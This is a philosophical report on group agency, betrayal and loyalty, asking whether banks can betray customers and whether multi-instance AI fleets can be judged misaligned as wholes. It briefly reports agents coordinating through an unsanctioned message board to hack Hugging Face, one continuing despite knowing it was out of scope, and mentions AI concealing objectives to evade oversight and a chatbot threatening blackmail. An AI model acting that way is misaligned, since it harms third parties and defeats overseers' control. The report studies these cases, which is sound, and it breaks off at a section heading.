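# Can a Company Betray You? Group Agency, Loyalty and Alignment Verdicts on Multi-Instance AI

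## The question, and what betrayal and loyalty mean

People say that a bank betrayed its customers, and lately they have begun to say that a fleet of AI agents was misaligned. Both judgements are about a whole made of many parts, thousands of employees in one case and hundreds of running programs in the other. Hardly anyone thinks the bank has a mind of its own, separate from its employees' minds, that feels things from a single point of view. Philosophers who study group agency ask how such judgements could still be literally true. Christian List and Philip Pettit, for instance, hold that some organized collectives are group agents, distinct from their members. This report asks whether a bank can literally betray its customers and, if so, whether that supports calling the fleet misaligned.

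People do say both sentences. In 2025 the Australian bank ANZ admitted, among other things, that it had failed to pay promised interest to tens of thousands of customers and to refund fees charged to thousands of customers who had died. "Time and time again ANZ betrayed the trust of Australians," said Joe Longo, chair of the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), in ASIC's *ANZ admits widespread misconduct and agrees to pay $240 million in penalties*. The court ordered $250 million, slightly more than the agreed sum, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $250 million combined penalties against ANZ*.

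The AI case dates from the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes how agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) run by OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), METR called this a "misalignment incident". That phrase describes the incident, and it leaves open whether the fleet as a whole was misaligned, or each agent in it, or only some of them. The comparison with banks might help with that question.

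### Alignment verdicts

An alignment verdict is a judgement that an AI system is aligned or misaligned with the people it should serve. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation. Anyone who gives a verdict must therefore say what is being judged and which properties it ought to have. People rarely ask what is being judged when the system is a single chatbot, but they have to ask when it is a multi-instance system. An instance is one run of a trained model on one conversation or task, and in a multi-instance system several instances work on a shared task or run side by side in one deployment. The possible objects of the verdict then include each instance, the model behind them, and the whole arrangement.

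There are also two ways to judge whether a system is misaligned. One is by its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment this way, as a propensity towards behaviours that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. The other is by its motives, so that a system is misaligned if it is aiming at the wrong thing, whatever it is doing at the moment. Takeover avoidance, one of the three concepts of alignment that Jha and colleagues distinguish, is of this second sort, because it counts an AI system as misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. The two tests can give different results. An AI system that hides its real objective until humans can no longer interfere passes the behavioural test for as long as it behaves well, but fails the motivational one throughout.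 In the other direction, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, and counts it as misaligned because nobody intended such outputs, regardless of whether the chatbot wanted anything.

In practice researchers mostly judge alignment by behaviour, because they know too little about AI systems' goals and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a common definition of alignment that covers goals, values and behaviours, but notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. METR nonetheless wants AI companies to find out which "motives" lay behind agents' misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause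 investigations*. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system may behave compliantly without being robustly aligned, though it concedes that nobody can yet measure the difference.

Neither test depends on whether harm occurred. Großmann warns that if people treat bad outcomes as proof of misalignment, the word comes to mean any failure. An aligned system can do damage by accident, and a misaligned one can be harmless for years. He draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known at the time. He asks people to likewise specify the intentions they will judge a system against before they look at what happened. The Hugging Face case meets that requirement fairly easily. Großmann quotes an agent that described the attack as outside the intended scope but continued anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing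 the same.

### The argument from corporations

Someone who wants to get from the bank to the fleet can reason in five steps. Call this the argument from corporations.

1. Some organizations can, as wholes, betray people or be loyal to them.
2. They do so without a unified consciousness, that is, without one point of view from which the organization feels anything.
3. What fits them for betrayal and loyalty is how they are organized: they make commitments, they respond to reasons, and they control what they do.
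4. Some multi-instance AI systems are organized in that way.
5. So people can judge those systems aligned or misaligned as wholes.

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the lack of a unified consciousness does not by itself rule out an alignment verdict. If a bank can betray people without having a point of view of its own, then a verdict on a fleet of agents can't be dismissed just because the fleet has no single mind that feels. The strong conclusion is that the verdicts are justified, because some actual AI system has the features that make a bank answerable as a whole.

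The weak conclusion needs the claims about organizations in steps 1 and 2, plus an unlisted assumption that an alignment verdict requires no more of its object than a charge of betrayal does. The strong conclusion also needs a correct account of which features of an organization make it open to a charge of betrayal, and evidence that an AI system has those features and doesn't just appear to. A person can consistently accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. She might think that a fleet could in principle deserve a verdict as a whole, but that every fleet so far has been a collection of separate programs.

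How much the argument matters depends on how one defines alignment. If one judges alignment by behaviour alone, a fleet that keeps breaking into other people's servers is acting against its developers' intentions whether or not it is an agent. The comparison with banks is then less necessary, though one still has to say whether the tendency belongs to the fleet or to its individual members. If one judges alignment by motives, the argument matters much more, because a motive has to belong to something, and the example of organizations is the best available reason to think it could belong to a collective.

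*The Specification Trap* gives some support to step 3, the claim that organization is what counts. It attributes what it calls guidance control to a system that can recognize morally relevant features of a situation, react appropriately to moral reasons, respond differently when the reasons differ, and keep its values coherent across contexts, regardless of whether the system has subjective experience. But it adds a condition that could block the argument at step 4. It holds that if a system's responsiveness to reasons consists entirely in optimization against a fixed reward signal, the system merely fits the description of something that responds to reasons. The paper acknowledges that how to check this for a given system is an open empirical question.

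All of this presupposes that we know what betrayal and loyalty are. The rest of the section is about that.

### Betrayed, let down, disappointed

Much of the recent philosophy of trust goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because a person who trusts relies on the other's good will. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may keep buying there because they expect new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They are then relying on other people's fear and no longer on their good will. Baier writes, "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." By contrast, Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, Baier says, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have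 let them down or betrayed their trust.

Things can go wrong in three ways. A prediction about someone can fail, which is disappointing. Someone we trusted can let us down. Or they can betray us. A letdown need not involve any ill will. In an example from Baier's *Trust* (1991), a therapist tells a patient to fall backwards into the arms of a fellow patient, who says "Trust me!" but turns out to be too weak to hold the weight. The faller has every right to be angry, but the catcher only misjudged his own strength. Baier's 1986 sentence leaves open what more is needed for a letdown to become a betrayal.

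Rowland Stout begins *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022) by complaining that most later writers on trust ignored the middle term. It became normal to say that trust is the kind of reliance that exposes you to betrayal, which makes it easy to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. Stout thinks that ordinary cases refute this. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, and the defender doesn't. You ask a stranger for the time, and the stranger gets it wrong. Someone takes your money on a promise not to spend it on drugs and then buys drugs. In each case trust failed, but "betrayal" is the wrong word.

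Stout's own account starts with trust, which he takes to be doing your part in a joint undertaking while relying on the other person to do theirs. This explains the case of Kant's neighbours without Baier's appeal to good will, because Kant and the people who set their clocks by him were not doing anything together. On this account, trust is primarily conduct, and the attitude of trust is a disposition to that conduct. A climber with nothing else to hold on to may grab the hand of a partner she thoroughly distrusts, and in grabbing it she trusts him to hold on. Stout needs this point to explain how Judas could betray Jesus, who expected it. By keeping Judas among the apostles, Jesus relied on him to do an apostle's part. A victim's suspicion therefore does not excuse the traitor, which matters for anyone who deals warily with a bank because they cannot live without one.

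Stout locates betrayal in joint undertakings that depend on loyalty, such as some friendships and love affairs. X betrays Y when their relationship includes a commitment to be loyal, Y has trusted X with a place in that relationship, and X breaches that trust by failing to stay loyal. The rest of this report uses this as its working definition.

Stout tests it on a bank robbery. The gang relies on its getaway driver to steal a fast car and bring it to the bank. If she turns up without one, the robbery fails and she has let the others down. If she tells the police about the plan, the robbery also fails, but she has betrayed them. The loss to the gang may be identical, so the size of the harm cannot explain the difference. A broken promise cannot explain it either. In another version, the robbers meet a passer-by on the way to the bank who assures them he will not go to the police, then does.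 Stout denies that he has betrayed anyone, because membership of the gang carries an expectation of loyalty and the passer-by, unlike the driver, was never a member.

Stout's example of the journal editor compares two failures in the same relationship. An author agrees to submit a paper by a certain date and misses it. The editor may be annoyed or resentful, but a sense of betrayal would be out of place. If the author instead writes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, Stout says the editor may feel betrayed, since their joint enterprise required some loyalty to succeed. He says only that this "might" count as a betrayal. That caution seems right, because under the definition we have to establish whether authors owe journals loyalty, and it is not obvious that they do.

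Sometimes the commitment is missing although both sides may feel it is there. Nick always cuts Stout's hair. One day Stout is in a hurry and goes to Simon, Nick's rival, and feels vaguely treacherous about it. The feeling is irrational, he argues. He had been a loyal customer, and Nick may have come to count on his custom, but he had never committed himself to going nowhere else. So there was reliance without the sort of trust that can be betrayed. This is the nearest Stout comes to the world of business, and it ought to make one hesitate over the bank. Years of regular dealing, with friendliness on both sides and money depending on it, do not add up to a commitment to be loyal. (The barber is also the wrong way round for present purposes, since there it is the customer who is under suspicion.)

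ASIC's Longo spoke of betrayed trust when discussing ANZ. At the press conference on the penalties, another ASIC speaker said that customers had trusted a bank of ANZ's size "to get it right" and that it had "fallen short" again, which is a letdown in Stout's terms. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which description is better.

Zac Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012) offers a rival account in which loyalty has no special place. Cogley starts from the victim's emotion. He argues that feeling betrayed and feeling disappointed can both consist of anger, sadness or disgust, but only the feeling of betrayal responds to the rupture of an important relationship. He thinks relationships such as friendship, romantic partnership and parenthood include a norm that the other person owes you good will because you are counting on them. He uses this norm to explain why Bernie Madoff, the financier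 who ran a vast fraud, could not properly feel betrayed when an intended victim turned him down. Madoff was counting on her good will, but she did not owe him any. The investors who had taken him for a friend could feel betrayed by him. Cogley describes the response to a shirt torn by the drycleaner as angry disappointment rather than betrayal, and he leaves open whether the norm applies between doctor and patient.

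Stout notes in a footnote that Cogley does not describe the importance of the relationship in terms of loyalty. The two accounts agree about most cases but seem to differ over a spouse who simply stops loving the other. Stout says this breaches a commitment but is not a betrayal. On Cogley's view, it is hard to see why it would not warrant feeling betrayed, since few things rupture a marriage more thoroughly. Stout's definition is therefore stricter, which makes it the better one to use here. An organization that meets it will probably meet Cogley's too, but one that meets Cogley's may not meet Stout's.

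Stout also insists that betraying a country or a political party is always a breach of the trust of persons, because "only people trust". When someone betrays a party, the people let down are the other members, who relied on him to do his part. This restricts who can be betrayed, but Stout's definition is less restrictive about the betrayer. All the betrayers in his examples are individual human beings, but the definition requires only that X have a commitment to be loyal and fail to keep it.

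### Does loyalty need a rival?

If betrayal is a failure of loyalty, what counts as betrayal depends on what loyalty is. Everyone in this debate agrees that loyalty is partial, in that one is loyal to some people and not to others, but they disagree about whether it must also be loyalty *against* someone.

George Fletcher held in 1993 that loyalty always involves three parties. A can be loyal to B only if some C, such as another lover, an enemy nation or a competing firm, might tempt A away. C need not have appeared yet. A is loyal because A would refuse to follow if C did. In 2007, Simon Keller more loosely described loyalty as an attitude and a pattern of conduct that consist in taking something's side. This suggests that there is another side, but it does not require a rival for the loyal person's allegiance.

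John Kleinig disagrees with Fletcher in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* entry. His loyal friend gets out of bed at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down, or takes a long and expensive flight to be best man at a wedding. In such cases, people are tempted to be disloyal by their own comfort or advantage, not by a third party competing for their services. Kleinig accordingly defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, where persisting may require sacrifices to secure the other's interests, or at least not to jeopardize them.

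Stout sides with Fletcher. He suggests that getting up at two in the morning to fetch a friend from the airport shows love rather than loyalty. A friend who would do anything for you except take your side against other people, because he is too cowardly, seems to have a weak claim to loyalty, however often he picks you up. Failing to stand up for a friend whom others are insulting is also a betrayal, while failing to fetch him at night is not.

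The coward is a good example, but it shows only that a loyal friend must be ready to take sides when sides form. It does not show, as Stout wants it to, that making a sacrifice when no one else is involved is not loyalty too. Kleinig fairly replies that love does not exclude loyalty and that someone moved by love will usually be showing both. The remark about betrayal is stronger. It suggests that even if Kleinig is right about loyalty, only some failures of loyalty are grave enough to be betrayals, and that these tend to be the ones where a person goes over to another side. Stout partly retreats to this position when he says he will use Fletcher's conception because it is the relevant one for betrayal.

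This difference matters for organizations. A firm that keeps its workers on at a loss through a bad year is loyal by Kleinig's standard, but by Fletcher's only if it would also turn down a tempting alternative to them. A bank that quietly keeps its customers' money has put itself first. It has also gone over to a rival only if its own profit, or its shareholders, can count as Fletcher's C. If nothing can, the bank has let its customers down, perhaps disgracefully, but has not betrayed them. I don't assume either answer here, and I use "loyalty" to mean standing by a particular person or group at some sacrifice or against rivals.

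### A checklist

Put together, these accounts supply a list of things to look for when someone says that an organization, or any other party, has betrayed people. Three of the items are common ground between Stout and most of his opponents, at least in outline:

- There is a relationship that includes a commitment to loyalty. The passer-by and the barber's customer fail on this point. Cogley would accept an obligation of good will in its place.
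- Someone is relying on that commitment. They need not feel confident, as the case of Judas shows, but they must have put themselves in a position where they lose something if the other party is disloyal.
- The failure is the party's own act. If the police had learned of the robbery by tapping the driver's telephone, the gang would have been just as badly off and she would have betrayed nobody. For an organization, this is the question whether the bank did it or merely someone who worked there.

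Whether motive is a fourth item is in dispute. Stout's definition does not mention one, and his getaway driver seems to betray the gang whether she talks for a reward, out of fear or from a bad conscience. Baier gives motive more weight. She holds that people who do what we trust them to do only because they fear the consequences of being caught are not trustworthy, however dependable, and she contrasts trustworthiness with the reliability of a mother cat or a well-programmed robot. If loyalty resembles trustworthiness in this respect, then calling a party disloyal is partly a claim about its motives. People who judge AI systems by their behaviour disagree with people who judge them by their motives over much the same question.

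The fifth item, a capacity to feel, is also disputed. It concerns the betrayer's feelings, whereas the anger and sadness Cogley describes are the victim's. Baier thinks that a trustworthy person will feel some concern for those who trust her, most noticeably when things go wrong, and the philosopher R. E. Ewin treated loyalty itself as an instinct to sociability. Kleinig replies that the test of loyalty is conduct, above all a readiness to stick with someone even at some sacrifice, and he gives the example of a lawyer who serves a client zealously but without sentiment. Even if betrayal requires a capacity to feel, that capacity cannot be enough. Fletcher observes that a dog that lets a burglar distract it with a steak has been badly trained but has not betrayed its owner. Most people would grant that the dog feels attachment, but it has no commitment that it could understand and break.

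## How a group can hold a view of its own

A bank can betray its customers only if the failure is the bank's own act, so the bank must be able to act. List and Pettit set out their theory of group agency most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They first describe what any agent must be like, human or not, and then argue that some organizations fit that description, although everything an organization thinks or does comes about through its members.

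### What an agent needs

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are. These are its beliefs.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These are its desires or goals.
- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

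None of the conditions mentions a brain or feelings. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, Pettit therefore introduces agency by asking what would lead us to call a simple imaginary device an agent. In his book with List, the device is a small robot that moves among cylinders on a table. It sets fallen cylinders upright and leaves them alone when all are standing. Its sensors register which cylinders are down, something in its workings favours upright ones, and its moving parts set the fallen ones upright. If someone knocks over another cylinder, an observer can predict what the robot will do without knowing anything about its wiring.

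Many collections of people fail these conditions. List gives the example of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at this moment. Nobody would explain anything better by ascribing beliefs and goals to all of them together. Strikers are a less obvious case, because they coordinate, may share intentions and may all gain from what they do. List nonetheless holds that the agents in a strike are the individual workers, as they are when villagers cooperate to provide something that benefits the whole village. (The union that called the strike may well be a group agent, if it has officers and settled ways of making decisions.)

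A group does not hold an attitude just because all its members do. In *Group Agents*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, O'Madagain (2012) points out that every member of Cuba's governing party might intend to have coffee with breakfast tomorrow, but it would be odd to conclude that Cuba intends to. Conversely, List argues that a group can remain an agent even if its members quarrel bitterly about its aims. The group needs a way to turn its members' many opinions into one set of beliefs and goals that it can act on. Voting is the obvious way, but it can go wrong.

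### Three directors and a promise

Suppose a firm has made its customers a promise about a product's safety and then receives reports of a fault. Its three directors have to decide whether the product has a serious fault (p), whether the promise covers such faults (q), and whether the promise requires the firm to warn customers (r). They agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| Director | p: serious fault | q: promise covers it | r: must warn |
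|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent. B sees the fault but thinks the promise doesn't extend to it, while C reads the promise broadly but thinks the fault is minor. Yet majorities hold that the fault is serious, that the promise covers it, and that the promise requires no warning. This pattern is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, and Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) gives their standard example. Three judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. Majorities answer yes to both questions, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Pettit argued that the same thing can happen in many other groups, whether or not a legal doctrine connects the questions.

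The board can avoid the contradiction in two ways. Under a premise-based procedure, it votes only on p and q and derives r from the results. The firm then holds that it must warn its customers, although two of its three directors think otherwise. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on r, and the firm holds that it need not warn anyone. This view is consistent, but the firm cannot easily explain it, because a majority of the directors would reject either possible reason. A and B would deny that there is no serious fault, and A and C would deny that the promise doesn't cover it.

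Which procedure is more likely to be right depends on the facts. Suppose each director has a 0.6 chance of being right about p and the same chance about q, and that all these judgements are independent. If there is a serious fault and the promise covers it, the premise-based procedure produces a warning about 42 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based one about 30 per cent. If the fault is real but the promise doesn't cover it, the premise-based procedure produces a needless warning about 23 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based one about 15 per cent. The firm's choice of procedure therefore depends partly on whether it would rather risk missed warnings or needless ones.

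The firm can break its promise without any of the directors being the culprit. Suppose that the board votes on all three questions and acts on the results. Its minutes record that the product has a serious fault and that the promise covers such faults, but the firm sends no warning. If the majorities on p and q are right, the firm has broken its promise after accepting both facts that made a warning due. But A voted to warn, B sincerely thought that the promise did not apply, and C sincerely thought that there was nothing serious to warn about. B and C each made one mistake, and the only director who knew that the firm owed a warning was A, who voted for it.

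Adopting the premise-based procedure doesn't rule this out. The firm would now officially hold that it must warn its customers. But if the cost of the letters came up as a separate budget item, B and C might still believe that no warning was due and vote it down. The firm would then break a promise after explicitly accepting what it required, and again neither B nor C would think he was breaking it.

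### The impossibility theorem

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that the problem is more general. Their theorem concerns procedures that take the members' judgements on connected questions and return the group's judgements on the same questions. One might want such a procedure to meet these conditions:

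- Universal domain: it works whatever combination of views the members hold, so long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: all members' votes have equal weight, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.
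- Completeness: the group arrives at an answer to every question on the agenda.
- Consistency: the group's answers do not contradict one another.

No procedure can meet all of these when the agenda contains two independent questions and a third that depends on both, as r depends on p and q.

The case of the three directors shows why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not r". The pair is different each time, but under anonymity it doesn't matter who the two are. Systematicity then requires the group to treat the three claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and r, which is also a contradiction because r holds only if p and q do. The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so other ways of counting the votes that meet these conditions fail too.

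The same reasoning extends to boards of other sizes. Adding directors in pairs, one who says yes to all three questions and one who says no to all three, gives a larger odd-numbered board and keeps the counts for p, q and "not r" equal. If a board with an even number of directors splits evenly on p, the group has to treat p and "not p" alike, so it must either contradict itself or leave the question open.

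A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. It could give up universal domain if its members could be seated in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes sits to one side of everyone who says no, as List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its views are as consistent as hers. The three directors cannot be seated this way. A must sit at one end because only she accepts r. But if B sits next to her, the answers to q run yes, no, yes, and if C does, the answers to p run yes, no, yes.

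Giving up completeness suits a committee that acts only when it is unanimous. It suits the firm less well, because its customers go unwarned while the question stays open. Giving up anonymity might mean having a dictator or, more sensibly, letting the engineers settle p and the lawyers settle q. List and Pettit call this division of labor a distributed premise-based procedure. The last option is to give up systematicity, as the ordinary premise-based procedure does by letting the group's answer to r follow from its answers to p and q. O'Madagain agrees that this looks like the best choice, partly because individuals reason in much the same way, and a person who has accepted p and q bases her answer to r on them instead of treating it as a new question.

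### Depending on the members without matching them

The firm's views come only from its directors' votes, but they need not match those votes on every question. List and Pettit call this dependence supervenience, a term from the philosophy of mind. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. O'Madagain illustrates this with dots that form a shape on a page. The shape cannot change unless some dots do, but different dots could make the same shape, so the shape is not identical with any particular collection of dots.

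On the board, the premise-based procedure has the firm accept r even though A is the only director who accepts it. If B and C had rejected both p and q, the directors' votes on r would still be one yes and two noes, but the firm would reject r. Knowing the directors' views on r is therefore not enough to know the firm's. It isn't necessary either, because their votes on p and q determine the firm's view.

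The firm can even hold a view that all its directors reject. This can happen with a third premise, for instance that the promise was still in force when the fault appeared, if each director rejects a different one of the three. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the firm concludes that it must warn its customers, although all three directors think it need not. This is why List and Pettit speak of a group having a mind of its own. The firm's view still comes from applying its procedure to the directors' votes, and List and Pettit reject the idea that some extra force brings a group to life, which they call emergentism.

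### From useful talk to real agents

The theorem establishes that the firm's attitudes can come apart from its directors' attitudes. It does not establish that the firm's attitudes are really beliefs and goals. For that, List has a separate argument from explanation:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organized collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
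3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that those collectives really are intentional agents.

The first premise depends on how social scientists explain things. Economists model firms as rational actors, and List remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested maximizer better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The second premise comes from the general view that we should treat as real whatever our best theories cannot do without. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on these grounds. The justification is provisional because theories change and there may be special reasons to distrust a particular one.

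List's conclusion sounds close to interpretivism, the view that Daniel Dennett made famous and Deborah Tollefsen has applied to groups. Dennett's test is whether we can predict what a thing does by taking the intentional stance towards it, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. On this view, an organization's agency consists in the success of the interpretation, so it makes little sense to ask whether a firm that passes the test is really an agent. List instead treats explanatory success as evidence that a firm has agency, and we might be wrong about whether it does.

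Players of Pac-Man naturally say that the ghosts want to catch Pac-Man, and this helps them predict where the ghosts will go. O'Madagain observes that this is no reason to think that patterns of pixels have desires, and he thinks our habit of ascribing desires to groups is no better a reason to think that groups have them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks useful prediction is sufficient for agency. It is less of a problem for List, since a programmer can explain every move the ghosts make from the code without mentioning desires. So the dispute depends on whether anyone could explain a firm's behavior without mentioning desires.

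### Are group agents fictions?

Some philosophers treat group agents as fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, sorts them into three camps and rejects all three. Expressive fictionalists think that calling a group an agent is a metaphor. Pragmatic fictionalists think that the agency belongs primarily to some distinct individual or set of individuals. Theoretical fictionalists think that a theory of the social world does not need group agents.

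List's appeal to the social sciences is an answer to the expressive view, since economists model firms with the same concepts they use for people. The discursive dilemma is a problem for the pragmatic view. If a dictator runs the firm, "the firm thinks" may well be shorthand for "the boss thinks". But in the example with three premises, no director holds the firm's view on the warning, so the phrase can't be shorthand for any individual's view.

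The theoretical view is harder to answer. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, renewed the fictionalist challenge to List and Pettit. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argued that only individuals exist and that groups are individuals who have synchronized their intentions. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of human evolution. Early humans who had to hunt together or starve learned to pursue a common goal, such as catching an antelope, with a role for each hunter. Much later, larger groups came to share conventions that everyone knew, so strangers could cooperate without first making a personal arrangement. According to Spiegel, this account explains collective behaviour without the need for a group agent.

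Spiegel grants that talking of group agents is shorter, but she denies that this is evidence that they exist. She compares the case to thermodynamics, which describes a gas in a few simple laws that physicists can reduce to the statistics of its particles. She expects that research might likewise come to describe group behaviour through individuals, however complicated the description became. The comparison does not obviously favour her, because physicists who reduced the gas laws to statistical mechanics found out what temperature is and did not conclude that gases have none. List and Pettit could accept a complete account of how a firm's decisions arise from its directors' votes and still say that the account describes how the firm makes up its mind.

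Spiegel also accuses List and Pettit of bringing in a group mind ad hoc. When aggregation fails, she writes, one could declare that the group has failed to form, or relax the conditions until the members assent to the result. But List and Pettit say much the same about failure, arguing in their book that a collection of people who act on majority opinion across connected issues could not in general meet the conditions for agency. They ascribe a mind only to groups that have organized themselves to avoid this problem, and a group does that by relaxing the conditions.

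She has a better case on indispensability. Suppose B and C help to send the letters because the premise-based procedure requires it, though both doubt that any warning is due. We can explain this without a group agent. Each knows the procedure's result, wants the board to keep working, and expects the others to abide by the result. With three directors, this explanation takes a few sentences and leaves nothing out, so the discursive dilemma does not by itself make the firm's agency indispensable. With fifty thousand employees, an explanation in terms of individuals would be unmanageable, and nobody has ever given one. List and Pettit add that such an explanation would leave out patterns in what the organization does, because many different arrangements of staff would produce the same behaviour.

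Whether this makes group agency indispensable depends on who has to explain the group's behaviour. List has in mind a social scientist observing the group, and his first premise is plausible for any observer who actually exists. Spiegel is thinking of what science could do in principle. But by her standard the agency of individual people might be dispensable too, if neuroscientists could one day predict their movements without mentioning beliefs. List and Pettit make this comparison themselves, and Spiegel replies that we have independent indications of minds in people but none of minds in groups. This leaves the realist with a justification that is only provisional, as List says.

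### Desires without feelings

O'Madagain had earlier said about desires what Spiegel says about minds in general. He accepts that a group's supposed attitudes may be irreducible to those of its members, but denies that this makes them attitudes. Something that supervenes on desires need not be a desire, just as a pile of chairs is not a chair. He also thinks there is reason to deny that groups have desires. List and Pettit agree that groups have no consciousness, and O'Madagain asks what it could mean to desire something without having any feelings about it.

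The logical point is correct, and it shows that the theorem alone cannot establish that a group has a view of its own. But List's argument from explanation ascribes goals to the firm because of how it behaves, whatever those goals are made from, so it doesn't rely on the inference that O'Madagain attacks. The question about feelings is more fundamental. The robot on the table feels nothing when a cylinder falls, yet it has a goal by the three conditions. Anyone who thinks that a real desire must involve feeling will say that neither the robot nor the firm has any, and will need another word for the state that makes the firm's conduct predictable. That word would work just as well for explaining what a firm does. Whether it would also support a charge of betrayal is a separate question.

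### The order of business

O'Madagain also doubts that the procedures make groups rational. When a board settles connected questions in sequence and lets earlier answers fix later ones, the result depends on the order. If the directors vote first on whether the product has a serious fault and whether the promise covers serious faults, the firm must warn its customers. If they vote first on whether the promise covers serious faults and then on whether a warning is required, they decide that it does and that no warning is required. The board must then conclude that the product has no serious fault, although two of the three directors believe that it has one. If they vote first on the fault and then on the warning, the board must conclude that the promise doesn't cover the fault. A chair who understood this could use the order of the votes to choose whether the board denies the fault or denies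 that the promise covers it.

List and Pettit recognize that people who control the agenda could exploit the order in which the group considers questions. O'Madagain objects that the group has no principled way to choose that order. Any argument for an order would itself have connected parts, and the group would have to decide in which order to consider those. If it stops the regress by following tradition or tossing a coin, it seems to have given up on reasoning. He concedes, however, that individuals may be no better off. People don't control the order in which they formed their convictions, and their reasons also run out eventually.

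Pettit has a more practical answer. Townsend explains that Pettit came to regard fixed sequences as too rigid, because a rational person who sees where her beliefs lead sometimes gives up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. He prefers the straw vote, in which the group takes provisional votes on every question, looks for contradictions, considers each way of removing them and then votes on which to adopt. This takes away the chair's power but does not guarantee a decision. Our directors could restore consistency by accepting r, dropping p or dropping q. A would favour the first, C the second and B the third, because each would vote for the views he or she already holds. The straw vote reveals the disagreement, but the board can resolve it only if someone listens to the others and changes her mind.

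### Who makes the group?

Townsend argues that Pettit's account, on which members become an agent by reasoning together, presupposes the group agent that it is meant to produce. He begins with a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Two want it to replace one or the other, but two want to keep the first programme and two want to keep the second. These wishes conflict, but that doesn't matter, because they come from different majorities and nobody supposed that the viewers had a single opinion. Inconsistency looks like a failing only in something that is already supposed to have one mind, so it is unclear why the judges or the directors should feel any pressure to be consistent as a body unless that body is already supposed to have one.

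As Townsend reconstructs the argument, Pettit replies that the directors, unlike the viewers, share a purpose. They have a joint intention, which Pettit defines entirely in terms of individual attitudes. Each intends that they together promote some purpose, each intends to play a part in it, each does so because they believe the others have similar intentions, and all of this is common knowledge among them. People with a joint intention have reason to care about contradictions, because a board that resolves both to warn and not to warn will achieve nothing. This does not require a group agent to exist beforehand. Townsend accepts the argument up to this point.

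He objects to the next step, in which the members jointly set up common goals, a body of judgements and procedures for developing them. He argues that anyone who takes part in collective reasoning stops acting as an independent agent in that role and becomes a piece of the group's machinery, and that people cannot jointly intend to be that. Moreover, Pettit says that in an individual the person reasons, and no part of the person does. By analogy, when a board takes a straw vote and repairs its contradictions, the board itself must be reasoning, so it must already be an agent.

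This seems too strict. When B agrees to the procedure, he can intend to vote on whether there is a serious fault, knowing that the firm's view on the warning may go against his own. Company founders routinely agree to such rules. There also doesn't have to be a first moment at which the group reasons for itself. Townsend himself allows that people can become trustworthy by being trusted, and a board might become able to reason as one body by trying to act as if it already could.

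His own suggestion is that a group may become an agent partly because outsiders recognize it as one, an idea he takes from Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. When customers accept a promise from the firm, and later quote one of its statements against another, they treat it as a single party that has to answer for both. This gives the directors a reason to keep the firm's views consistent, one they would lack if nobody ever asked the firm to explain itself.

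## Whether an organization can betray its customers

Stout's definition of betrayal requires a breached commitment to loyalty. A shop that sells someone a faulty kettle has let her down and may legally owe her a refund, but it has not betrayed her, because it never committed itself to taking her side. Most dealings between companies and customers involve no such commitment. A company could therefore be a group agent in List and Pettit's full sense, and treat its customers badly, without being able to betray them. A claim that a bank betrayed its customers needs evidence that the bank made such a commitment.

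### Which dealings call for loyalty

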